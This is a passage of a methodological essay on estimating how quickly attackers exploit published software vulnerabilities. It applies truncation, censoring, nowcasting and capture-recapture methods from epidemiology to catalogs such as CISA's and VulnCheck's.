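Biologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later counting the marked fish in a second catch. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a biologist marks 7 fish and then finds that 40% of the second catch are marked. The 7 marked fish are therefore probably about 40% of the fish in the pond, which gives an estimate of 7 / 0.4, or about 17 fish, compared with a true number of 18.

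This method, called capture-recapture, works with lists too. If the first list has M entries, the second has C and they share R, the estimated total is

N = M × C / R.

The total number of exploited vulnerabilities can be estimated from figures in the telescope study, though Pauley and colleagues didn't do so. The telescope recorded 63 vulnerabilities, CISA listed 424 from the same publication period, and 44 were on both lists. This gives an estimate of 63 × 424 / 44, or about 607. The two lists together contain 443, so by this estimate both missed about 164.

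Bilge and Dumitraş's data allow a similar estimate. Their automated search found 18 zero-days, seven of which were already known, and Symantec's analysts had reported 43 for the same four years. If all seven were among the analysts' 43, the estimated total is 18 × 43 / 7, or about 111. That agrees with the researchers' own guess that there were perhaps more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

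Both estimates are probably too low. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a vulnerability more likely to be on the other. But a severe flaw in popular software attracts many attackers, so a telescope is likely to record it and CISA is likely to hear about it. Pauley and colleagues found that both lists leaned toward severe vulnerabilities. Obscure flaws tend to be missing from both, so the lists overlap more than they would if they were independent, and the estimated total is too small.

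VulnCheck runs decoy hosts with real vulnerable software. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on these hosts that used 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities it counted as newly exploited. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61, so its catalog leaves out many flaws that attackers use. Garrity describes two that CISA had not listed, both in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers used them to break in, steal passwords and keys, and run software that mines cryptocurrency.

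CISA lists 12 of the 61 vulnerabilities attacked on VulnCheck's decoys, or about 20%, but its share of all exploited vulnerabilities could be different. Even if the 61 were a random sample, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 12% to 31%. They aren't random, because decoys attract indiscriminate attacks on whatever software VulnCheck chose to install. CISA also leaves out flaws with no remedy or no bearing on federal interests, and it may still add some of the 49 it hasn't listed. The decoys also miss many exploited vulnerabilities, having recorded attacks on only 12% of VulnCheck's 495.

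Capture-recapture badly underestimates the total when one list copies another. Almost every exploited vulnerability in the EU's database is also in CISA's catalog. Two lists of 1,500 entries that share 1,497 give an estimated total of 1,503, although VulnCheck's catalog alone has three times as many. The close match shows only that the lists have a common source. VulnCheck's catalog also draws on CISA's, so comparing those two has the same problem. The method overestimates the total when the lists cover different specialties. A catalog of WordPress attacks and one of phone attacks would share almost nothing, so the estimated total would be enormous.

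The two lists must also count the same thing. *The Missing 88% of Exploits*, by the security company Miggo, found that only 69 of 572 open-source vulnerabilities with public exploit code were in CISA's catalog, and concluded that the catalog had missed 88% of "real exploits". But as Miggo acknowledges, public exploit code doesn't prove that an attack took place. CISA was right to leave out any of the other 503 that nobody had attacked, and Miggo's figures don't show how many those were.

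### Europe's new reporting duty

Manufacturers are often the first to learn that attackers are exploiting their products, and until recently most could choose whether to tell the authorities. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required those that sell hardware or software in the EU to report such exploitation. According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

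The reporting duty for manufacturers could affect which attacks get counted more than any new sensor network would. Some reports will probably reveal zero-days that vendors would once have fixed without mentioning an attack, which would lower the average time to exploit. Others may reveal late attacks on old products, which would raise it. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before the duty began. The reports will therefore cover old attacks unevenly, and adding them to an existing catalog will create a break in the data in September 2026.

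The EU also counts exploitation more narrowly than CISA does. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, which seems to exclude the failed attempts that CISA counts. The reporting form for vulnerabilities has no field for the date of the first attack, although the form for security incidents has fields for when an incident occurred and when it was detected. Analysts may again have to use the date of a report instead of the date of the attack.

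How much of this reaches public catalogs and how soon depends on the authorities. ENISA will add vulnerabilities to the EU's public database once they have a fix, and national teams can delay sharing a report when spreading it would be dangerous. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028. By then the data should have a second break, because organizations that maintain open-source software come under the same reporting duty on December 11, 2027. To measure either break, analysts will need to keep a version of their series without the new reports.

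## Corrections borrowed from disease surveillance

In the 1980s, epidemiologists wanted to know how long people infected with HIV take to develop AIDS. Most patients didn't know when they had caught the virus, but for those infected by a blood transfusion, the date of the transfusion was the date of infection. However, researchers learned of these people only once they had AIDS, and nobody knew how many others carried the virus. A person infected in 1984 could appear in data from 1986 only if the disease had developed within two years.

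Early estimates of the AIDS incubation period varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cite two analyses with means of 4.5 and 15 years. Their own figure was 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. A later study of French patients, *Incubation time for AIDS from French transfusion-associated cases*, put the mean at 5.3 years and described earlier confidence intervals more than 100 years wide.

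Statisticians developed several corrections for these data, and others improved those corrections during the Covid-19 pandemic. An analyst can apply them to data on exploited vulnerabilities.

### Adjusting the likelihood for follow-up

Suppose an analyst thinks that times to exploit follow an exponential distribution and wants to estimate its mean. The usual method is to choose the mean that maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded delays. The analyst calculates the likelihood by multiplying together the values of f(t) for each vulnerability, where f(t) is roughly the chance of a delay of exactly t days.

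Right truncation makes this wrong, because a vulnerability with L days of follow-up can be in the catalog only if its delay was at most L days. The chance of that is F(L). The corrected contribution is therefore

f(t) / F(L),

with each vulnerability's own delay and follow-up. For an old vulnerability, F(L) is close to 1 and the division changes little. For a young one it matters a lot, since a short delay is weak evidence of fast attackers when a long delay couldn't have been recorded.

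For this correction, the analyst needs the dates when a vulnerability was published, when it was first exploited, and when someone read the catalog. The correction estimates the whole distribution of delays from publication to first exploitation, including delays longer than any recorded so far. The estimate is reliable only if the chosen type of distribution is right, the same distribution applies to all the vulnerabilities, and the catalog doesn't favor short delays for some other reason.

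For example, suppose every vulnerability in a catalog has had one year of follow-up and the average recorded delay is 150 days. The usual method gives a mean delay of 150 days. The corrected estimate is about 335 days, which implies that a third of the exploitations haven't happened yet.

The correction can also be very unstable. If the average recorded delay were 180 days instead of 150, the corrected mean would be about 12 years. If it were half a year or more, the correction would give no finite answer. When attackers are extremely slow, the few exploitations in the first year are spread almost evenly across it, so their average delay is about six months whether the true mean is 20 years or 200. Small differences in the recorded average can therefore produce a confidence interval 100 years wide.

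The method works well when delays are shorter. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020), Overton and colleagues estimated the incubation period of Covid-19 from 65 early cases. The correction raised the estimated mean from 3.49 days to 4.69, the chance of falling ill more than 14 days after infection from 0.06% to 0.75%, and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. Corrected estimates from larger, later data sets were very similar, which is good evidence that the correction worked.

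### Running time backward

Analysts often don't know which type of distribution to choose. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) avoids the choice by analyzing the data in reverse time.

Normally an analyst would ask what share of the flaws still unexploited after five months are exploited in the sixth. A catalog can't answer this, because it leaves out unexploited flaws. But it can show what share of the flaws exploited within six months took the full six, as long as the analyst counts only flaws with at least six months of follow-up. Seaman and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts from the longest delay:

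1. Take the longest recorded delay, j.
2. Count the vulnerabilities that had at least j months of follow-up and a delay of at most j. Call this number M.
3. Count how many of them had a delay of exactly j. Call this number D.
4. Calculate 1 − D/M, the estimated share of exploitations within j months that took less than j months.
5. Repeat for the next shorter delay, and so on. The estimated share exploited within t months is the product of these results for all delays longer than t.

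Here are ten invented vulnerabilities. A delay of zero means that attackers exploited the flaw by publication day.

| Follow-up | Recorded delays (months) |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 0, 2, 5, 10 |
| 6 months | 0, 2, 5 |
| 3 months | 0, 0, 2 |

Only the four oldest vulnerabilities can show whether a ten-month delay is common. One of the four took that long, so the estimated share exploited sooner is three quarters. For the five-month delay, the analyst also includes the vulnerabilities with six months of follow-up but leaves out the one that took ten months. Two of the resulting six took five months.

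| Delay j (months) | M | D | 1 − D/M | Exploited sooner than j, corrected | Exploited sooner than j, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4/7 | 29% | 40% |

The correction lowers the zero-day share from 40% to 29% and raises the mean delay from 2.6 to 4.2 months. It in effect adds four missing vulnerabilities, one to the group with six months of follow-up and three to the group with three months.

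These additions are right only if attackers treated all three groups alike. If attackers had sped up and exploited every vulnerability in the youngest group within three months, that group's count would already be complete, and the correction would have added three exploitations that will never happen. Pooling old and new vulnerabilities is valid only if attackers haven't sped up, so it can't show whether they have. Charniga and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't fully account for delays that change over time. They recommend studying such changes by comparing groups defined by the date of the first event, here publication.

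Regression is one way to make the comparison. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, developed models in which the share of events that occur within any given time in one group equals the share in another group raised to a constant power. If attackers exploited 25% of the older flaws within a month and the estimated power is one half, then they exploited 50% of the newer ones within a month, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Seaman and colleagues note that such a model still works when the groups are defined by the date of the first event, but only delays short enough to be observed in both groups provide evidence for the comparison.

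### What the data can't show about slow attacks

In the example with ten vulnerabilities, the estimated share exploited within 12 months is 100%. As with the Zero Day Clock's survival curves, the procedure gives this result however attackers behave. If attackers exploited as many flaws after the first year as during it, the ten records would be the same, but the true shares would be half as large, at 14% by publication day, 25% within two months and 37.5% within five.

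Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) found that this problem made it hard to estimate, from the American transfusion data, the total number of people infected or the time by which half of them would develop AIDS. The analyst can fill the gap by assuming a particular distribution, but the answer then depends heavily on that assumption.

Seaman and colleagues studied 304 people who had died with Covid-19 by April 5, 2020. The average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and only 2% had survived for more than 30 days. After correcting for truncation, they estimated the share of people who would survive that long among all those who would eventually die. The estimates varied widely, from 21% to 88%, depending on the distribution and the method. The two distributions they tried gave similar curves over the range of delays that the data covered, so a good fit in that range was not evidence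 that either was right for longer delays.

The estimates can be imprecise even within that range, because information about the longest delays comes only from the few oldest cases. If the ten invented vulnerabilities included one more from the oldest group with a ten-month delay, all three corrected percentages would fall by a fifth. Seaman and colleagues advise ending the estimate at a shorter delay, which more cases are old enough to show. This makes the estimate more precise, but it then covers only events within that shorter time.

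The launch of a catalog cuts off data at the other end. Once an analyst discards the misleading dates from a catalog's first batch, a vulnerability published a year before the launch can appear only if its recorded delay was longer than a year. This is called double truncation, and the guide *Nonparametric Analysis of Doubly Truncated Data* describes software for a set of AIDS cases with the same problem. If a is the number of days from publication to the launch, the corrected contribution becomes

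f(t) / (F(L) − F(a)).

But information about fast attacks then comes only from vulnerabilities published after the catalog launched in November 2021. Measuring how quickly attackers exploited flaws from 2018 requires older records of the attacks themselves, because no formula can recover that speed from the catalog.

### Dates with a range

Most exploitation dates have no time of day, so if a flaw is published on Monday and attacked on Wednesday, the real delay could be anything from just over one day to just under three. Charniga and colleagues recommend always adjusting for this interval censoring, which occurs when the analyst knows only the range in which an event happened. To adjust for it, the analyst replaces f(t) with F(b) − F(a), the probability that the delay was between a and b days, and then divides by F(L) as before.

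Bonhomme and Dulaunoy record these ranges in their data. When a vulnerability's exploitation and patch have the same date, they record an interval between −1 and +1 day, with the order unknown, where other analysts might record zero. They did this for 89 of the 455 vulnerabilities that had both dates and weren't from batch days. They also treat a time of exactly midnight as meaning the whole day.

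Wider ranges can change an average much more. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on March 1 and exploitation is reported only as occurring in the second quarter. The delay was between 31 and 121 days. Mandiant's rule of taking the latest possible date gives 121, and the midpoint is 76. But if delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the expected delay for an attack in this period is only about 56 days, because earlier attacks are more likely than later ones. Charniga and colleagues advise against using midpoints for this reason.

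A catalog listing date is harder to use because it gives only the latest date on which the attack could have happened. An attack on publication day could be listed a week or a year later, so any set of listing dates is consistent with very fast attackers. If an analyst enters every listing date only as a latest possible date, the best-fitting distribution places all the attacks at or before the shortest time from publication to listing in the data. To avoid this, the analyst also needs an earliest possible date. Stored network traffic like that of Pauley and colleagues could supply one by showing the last day on which sensors that would have detected the attack recorded none.

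### Counting exploitations that aren't listed yet

Nowcasting means estimating how many events have happened so far, including those not yet reported. If 40% of reports arrive within a month of the event, 80 reports for the latest month imply about 200 events (80 / 0.4).

The analyst has to get the 40% from earlier months, using a table of exploitations by the month they happened and the time until they were listed. In this invented example, the exploitations from March have had one month to be listed when someone reads the catalog, and listing takes at most three months.

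| Month of first exploitation | Listed in the first month | Second month | Third month | Total so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| February | 88 | 66 | Not yet known | 154 | 220 |
| March | 80 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 80 | 200 |

The listing delays are right-truncated too, so the analyst again starts with the longest delay. Of January's 200 listings, 60 came in the third month, so 70% came within two months. For January and February together, 126 of the 294 listings within two months came in the second month. The share listed in the first month is therefore 0.7 × (1 − 126/294), or 40%. Dividing February's total by 0.7 and March's by 0.4 gives the estimates in the last column. Without this correction, exploitation would seem to have fallen by 60% since January.

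Epidemiologists have used this approach for delays in reporting and diagnosis. Kalbfleisch and Lawless applied their models to the time between an AIDS diagnosis and its report. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* uses a similar method to estimate how many people with this nerve disease were missing from a register because doctors hadn't yet diagnosed them. For Covid-19, *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) gives an algorithm that likewise starts with the longest delays and adds more recent cases as it moves to shorter ones.

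The March estimate of 200 has a range of about 165 to 235 from chance alone. A change in listing speed could cause a larger error. If the catalog's operators now list half of all exploitations in the first month, 80 listings imply only 160 exploitations. An analyst who still assumed 40% would estimate 200, which is 40 too many. CISA's June 2026 directive and the EU's new reporting duty could both change listing speed, so shares estimated from earlier months may no longer apply. Nowcasting also can't count exploitations that are never listed.

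This kind of table isn't possible for most exploited vulnerabilities, because their only exploitation date is the date the catalog listed them, which makes the listing delay zero by definition. An analyst can instead nowcast from publication to listing, since both dates are usually available. If 60% of listings come within six months of publication, a group of vulnerabilities with 30 listings after six months should end up with about 50. This predicts how many vulnerabilities the catalog will list, which is useful to people planning patches, but it doesn't show when the attacks began.

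### Using the full list of CVE records

The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to statistical software for truncated data, explains that truncation often arises when researchers can't identify the people at risk until the second event occurs. Researchers in San Francisco avoided this problem by comparing known infections with known diagnoses, which they could do because they had a lot of information about when HIV had spread among the city's gay men. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) reported a median incubation period of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier estimates.

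Security analysts are in an even better position because CVE records already list the vulnerabilities at risk. The system that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined held 418,263 CVE records, and only 3,690 CVE identifiers (about 0.9%) had any evidence of exploitation. Once an analyst joins the records to a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, the unexploited flaws are right-censored instead of missing.

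The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

1. Take every CVE record published in the chosen period.
2. Match the records to the catalog by identifier. Note the time to exploit for each match, and the follow-up for each record without one.
3. For each day after publication, divide the number of flaws first exploited that day by the number that were still unexploited and under observation.
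4. Subtract each of these fractions from one and multiply the results up to day t. This gives the share still unexploited after t days.

Zero-days count as exploited on day zero. The next table compares two invented cohorts with and without the join.

| | Older cohort | Newer cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 12 months | 3 months |
| CVE records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exploited within 3 months | 60 | 60 |
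| Exploited in months 4 to 12 | 40 | Not yet known |
| Exploited within 3 months, as a share of catalog entries | 60% | 100% |
| Exploited within 3 months, as a share of all records | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The join shows that attackers exploited the same share of both cohorts in the first three months, although the catalog alone makes attackers seem to have become much faster. The analyst doesn't have to assume that attackers behaved the same way in both periods, because the share exploited can be measured separately for each cohort up to the length of its follow-up. Seaman and colleagues explain that censoring hides only what happens after observation ends, while truncation also leaves the earlier shares uncertain.

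The estimator can also combine cohorts, and for these two it gives a one-year exploitation rate of 1.0%. Dividing all 160 known exploitations by all 20,000 records would give 0.8%, which is too low because the newer cohort hasn't been observed for a full year.

CVE records as a whole have no median time to exploit, because the share exploited never comes close to 50%. Analysts can instead report the share exploited within 7, 30 or 90 days. Charniga and colleagues point out that excluding right-censored cases is equivalent to truncating the data, so dropping the unexploited records to get a median brings back the original problem.

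Martinuz and Ceravolo caution that attackers may have used flaws missing from CISA's catalog, and the join doesn't reveal those attacks. The 0.6% in the example is the share both exploited and listed, so it also depends on ascertainment.

### What a surge in CVE records does

Lbath and colleagues found that the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026. This affects any share calculated from the total number of records. Suppose attackers exploit 200 of one year's 40,000 vulnerabilities within 30 days, and 300 of the next year's 90,000. The number exploited within 30 days rises by half, while the share falls from 0.50% to 0.33%. Defenders have more fast attacks to deal with, even though any given vulnerability is less likely to be attacked quickly.

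Changing the rules for issuing records can have the same effect, even if the software stays the same. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began issuing its own CVE records in February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project then issued about ten times as many records as others had issued for the kernel before, because it assigns one to any fix for a weakness or unexpected result. If attackers exploited three kernel flaws a year throughout, while annual records rose from 300 to 3,000, the exploited share would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

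Analysts can limit this problem by reporting the number of exploitations alongside the share, and by following a fixed set of products or issuers. They can also calculate what fraction of the flaws exploited within 90 days were exploited within 30. Flaws that nobody exploits don't affect this fraction. It measures how fast attackers are when they attack within 90 days, while the share of all records measures how often they attack.

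A surge in records during the year also shortens the typical follow-up. The monthly number of records rose so steeply in 2026 that a year-end reading would include many flaws that had been public for only two or three months. Unlike a simple yearly percentage, the Kaplan-Meier estimator accounts for this because it uses each record's own follow-up time.

The list of records isn't entirely stable either. Martinuz and Ceravolo corrected their reconstruction for records that the NVD had rejected and later reinstated. CVE records are also published some time after their numbers are assigned. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) used Kaplan-Meier curves of this delay to estimate when assigned numbers would become public. Such estimates help predict the size of the denominator, but time to exploit should still be measured from publication.

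### How far analysts have used these methods

No published study appears to have applied a truncation-adjusted estimator to exploitation dates or nowcast recent exploitation. The methods are decades old and many have free software, so the main obstacles are probably unfamiliarity and poor data on exploitation dates.

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, come fairly close. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a more flexible relative of the exponential, to 1,362 intervals between publication and listing by CISA. They left out 131 vulnerabilities listed on publication day and another 131 listed before it. Their result implies that a vulnerability's daily risk of exploitation declines with age. With the steepest decline in their recommended range, the risk on day 90 is about a tenth of the risk on day 1.

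The paper warns that vulnerabilities can be listed well after they are exploited and that CISA's catalog isn't a random sample, but it describes no adjustment for truncation. In its data, truncation makes long delays look rarer than they are, and backfill makes them look more common. The decline in risk may well be real, but these data can't show how steep it is.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) uses a Kaplan-Meier curve to plot the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first exploitation by advanced attackers, such as state-backed groups. Roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities were exploited before publication and another 27% within a month after it. The curve covers only vulnerabilities used in known campaigns, so it doesn't give the risk for an ordinary CVE record. The share exploited before publication is high partly because vendors sometimes learn of a flaw, and publish it,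 only after someone sees an attack.

A study by Householder and colleagues followed 75,807 vulnerabilities from 2013 to 2020, including those with no public exploit, according to Przymus and colleagues. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that 3,164 of them, about 4%, had public exploit code. The study therefore had the right denominator, but its end point was the publication of an exploit, which can happen without any attack.

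### What a careful estimate should report

Charniga and colleagues give checklists for estimating and reporting delays, and most of their advice applies directly to vulnerabilities. They recommend publishing estimates both with and without the truncation correction, so readers can see how much it changes the results. They also recommend trying several distributions, reporting percentiles and confidence intervals as well as an average, and sharing data and code. If delays can be negative, the distribution should allow negative values. For vulnerabilities, it may be clearer to estimate the share of zero-days separately and then fit a distribution to the rest.

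They warn against correcting for both truncation and growth in the number of cases, which would make attackers look too slow.

Analysts also have to publish the date they read the catalog, so that others can correct their results for truncation. *Incubation Period and Serial Interval of Mpox in 2022 Global Outbreak* corrected the results of two earlier studies that gave the last day covered by their data, but could not correct two others that left it out. If a catalog changes daily, analysts should also keep a dated copy, because later edits can remove or alter the entries they used.

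| Source of bias | Correction | Data needed | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right truncation, using only the catalog | Divide by F(L), or use the reverse-time estimator | Publication, exploitation and reading dates | Delays longer than the longest follow-up; changes in speed if old and new flaws are pooled |
| Right truncation, using all CVE records | Join the records to the catalog and use the Kaplan-Meier estimator | Every CVE record with its publication date | Exploitation that nobody listed; anything after the end of follow-up |
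| Imprecise dates | Interval censoring | Earliest and latest possible dates | Attacks with no earliest possible date |
| Listing delay | Nowcasting | Separate dates for exploitation and listing | Recent changes in listing speed; attacks never listed |
| Catalog launch and backfill | Remove backfilled entries and adjust for double truncation | Launch date and a way to identify backfill | The speed of attacks before the launch |
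| Growth in the number of vulnerabilities | Group by publication date | Publication dates | Right truncation, which needs its own correction |
| Surge in CVE records | Follow fixed products or issuers, and report counts with shares | Product and issuer for each record | Changes in the kinds of flaws reported within the fixed set |
| Changes in ascertainment | Search stored data, or use capture-recapture | Unchanged sensors, or independent lists | Attacks that every observer tends to miss |

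## The trend when every year gets the same follow-up

The simplest fair comparison needs no statistical model. An analyst counts only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a fixed window after publication, such as 90 days, and leaves out vulnerabilities that have been public for less time than that.

Without a window, the share exploited within t days looks like F(t)/F(L), where L is the length of follow-up, which is shorter for recent years. A 90-day window makes the share F(t)/F(90) for every year, so any change in it must come from the attackers, how the catalog records them, or chance.

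Giving every cohort the same 90-day window corrects the trend but not the level. The invented attackers never change and always exploit 30% of flaws as zero-days, but without the window that share seemed to rise to 72% in the youngest cohort. With it, the measured share is 72% in every cohort. That is far too high, but the error is the same every year, so the analyst correctly finds no change.

### CISA's listings within 90 days

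Lbath and colleagues used this method on CISA's catalog. They matched its listing dates to the CVE records published by October 31, 2026, and kept the flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record's publication. This excluded the old flaws that CISA added after opening the catalog. They also required at least 104 days of follow-up, so their figures for 2026 cover only records published up to mid-July.

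The median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. The share of each year's flaws that CISA listed on or before the day the record appeared was between 24% and 30%, also with no trend.

*Certifying Ghosts* used nearly the same listings, taken from the EU's database, but without a window.

| Publication year | Median without a window (*Certifying Ghosts*) | Median with a 90-day window (Lbath and colleagues) |
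|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 202 days | Not measured |
| 2022 | 24 days | 2 to 5 days |
| 2023 | 5 days | 2 to 5 days |
| 2024 to 2026 | Under 10 days | 2 to 5 days |

Without a follow-up window, the median falls from 24 days to five between 2022 and 2023. Most of that drop disappears with a 90-day window, so it must have come mainly from flaws that CISA listed after more than 90 days. Flaws from 2022 had a year longer to be listed late. Attackers may also have returned to them unusually often, but a 90-day window can't show whether they did.

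Lbath and colleagues also looked for the first public exploit code in Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub. The median was five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. If AI had made exploits much easier to write, the code might be expected to appear sooner. But the median could also rise if AI helps people write exploits for obscure flaws that would once have had none, and they get to those flaws later, even if popular flaws get exploits as quickly as before.

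### The number exploited within a month

Garrity grouped the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's catalog by the half-year in which they were published. Of those published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days. He compares this with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. He labels these two figures only by year, but they must also cover half-years, because VulnCheck's data for the whole of 2025 contain 336 vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days.

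This count is a useful check on the median from CISA's catalog because slow cases and a surge in CVE records that nobody exploits can't affect it. The number of records was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but attackers exploited about as many new flaws within a month as before, so the share exploited that quickly fell.

The count for 2026 may still grow, because a flaw published on June 30 had no follow-up by the end of the half-year, and Garrity marks the recent figures as incomplete. But VulnCheck has gained observers since 2024, which should have raised the count even if attackers had not changed their behavior. With about 200 flaws in each half-year, a difference of less than about 20% could also be due to chance.

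### How the median fell from 120 days to 80

VulnCheck's overall median time to exploit fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which seems to contradict the steady count. But the share exploited by publication day also fell, from 29.0% to 23.4%, which suggests slower exploitation. These figures group vulnerabilities by the date of first exploitation and don't use a fixed follow-up window. Garrity gives the underlying counts.

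| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

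The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published record yet.

The share exploited within 31 days barely changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026. The largest change was in the share of flaws that had been public for more than a year, which fell from 36% of the total in 2025 to 30% in 2026.

Losing slow cases lowers a median even if nobody gets faster, and the smaller share of flaws older than a year is enough to explain the fall here. In both periods, the median is in the row for 32 to 365 days. It was about 47% of the way through the flaws in that row in 2025 and about 37% in 2026. If the first three rows for 2025 had stayed the same but flaws older than a year had made up only 30% of the total, as in 2026, the median would have been 29% of the way through, even earlier than it was in 2026.

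At least two things other than faster attackers could explain that smaller share. The number of CVE records has grown, which gives attackers more young flaws to choose from. The sensors VulnCheck added in 2025 may also have found long-running attacks on old flaws. If many of those flaws entered the catalog that year, they would have raised the median for 2025 but not for 2026.

Garrity writes that vulnerabilities are being listed "much faster overall", but his counts better fit his other conclusion, that the volume and speed of exploitation are holding steady.

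### A fixed window with a steep rise

One series with equal follow-up does rise. Among the newly announced flaws that CrowdSec tracks, the share attackers exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in the last quarter of 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026).

Truncation can't explain this, because CrowdSec published the figures in late October, when even flaws from June had been public for more than 90 days. CrowdSec's dates also come from attacks its software detected on users' servers, which are better evidence than catalog listings.

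The weakness is that CrowdSec tracks only some CVE records and can change which ones. Suppose attackers exploit 40 flaws every quarter. If CrowdSec tracks 500 flaws, including those 40, the exploited share is 8%. If it gets better at predicting what attackers will use and tracks only the 60 likeliest targets, including the same 40, the share is 67%. Without the number tracked each quarter, a reader can't distinguish better selection from more exploitation. The 2026 figure is also based on few cases, since CrowdSec gives a count of 42 flaws for that quarter.

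### Changes of hours

A listing date is a poor measure of anything that happens within a few days. If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw on the day it is published instead of two days later, but the victim still notices at the same time, CISA lists the flaw on the same day as before. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note more generally that a listing made a few days after exploitation began looks the same as one made on the day it began.

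Many attacks start within that blind spot. Of 332 exploited flaws that CrowdSec tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026, attackers used 121 (36%) within a day of publication. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck usually found evidence of exploitation before CISA listed the flaw, often by days, months or even years.

Demonstrations suggest that AI would cut the time to exploit to hours. Lbath and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. If criminals did the same, the real time to exploit could fall from two days to two hours while the median listing time stayed between two and five days.

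The share that CISA lists by publication day has a similar problem, because it misses many zero-days. In *Time to next exploit*, written for the security company WithSecure, Robinson (2025) combined CISA's catalog with a separate list of zero-days. By his figures, about 54% of the CISA-listed flaws published in 2024 were zero-days. Yet in the 90-day comparison, CISA listed no more than 30% of any year's flaws by publication day.

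In Robinson's counts, an average of 9.6 zero-days a month were published between January and May 2025, 46% more than the monthly average for 2024. The number had fallen by 5% the year before. The listing dates don't show this increase. Missing slow cases can't inflate the 2025 count, but it is based on only 48 flaws, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 25 comparisons.

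### How many flaws are fast

The median delay among fast cases doesn't depend on how many fast cases there are. If CISA lists 100 of one year's flaws within 90 days and 200 of the next year's, and the delays are spread the same way, the median stays the same even though defenders have twice as many urgent flaws to fix.

CISA's catalog grew faster in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, compared with 224 in the same part of 2025. Some additions are old flaws, so the increase doesn't show how many new flaws attackers exploited quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo used equal follow-up, counting only flaws listed within 30 days of publication. They found about 9.5 per month of publication in 2025 and 11 in early 2026, a difference well within chance.

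Most of the growth came after June 5. Aviatrix counted 128 additions by that date, or about six a week. The remaining 196 came in the next 25 weeks, at about eight a week. CISA's new directive also took effect in June, so some of the increase may come from a change in how the agency lists flaws.

The 90-day comparison hardly covers this period, because it stops in mid-July 2026 and VulnCheck's count stops at the end of June. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April, and GLM 5.3, a comparable open-weight model, came out in August. The flat results therefore describe attackers before they could download GLM 5.3. Equal follow-up causes this delay because the newest flaws can't count until the full window has passed, so a longer window means a longer wait. Flaws published in August won't all have 104 days of follow-up until mid-December.

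### What samples of this size can detect

By mid-2025, CISA had listed 146 flaws published in 2023 and 146 published in 2024, by Robinson's count. CISA listed some of them more than 90 days after publication, so the yearly samples in the 90-day comparison were probably smaller, perhaps about 100 flaws each.

If 27 of 100 flaws have a listing date on or before publication day, the margin of error for the share is

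1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100) ≈ 0.087,

or about nine percentage points either way. For a comparison of two years, the uncertainty of both counts. The last column shows how far the share would have to rise for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Flaws in each year | Margin of error for a 27% share | Rise needed between two years |
|---|---|---|
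| 100 | 9 points | From 27% to 46% |
| 146 | 7 points | From 27% to 43% |

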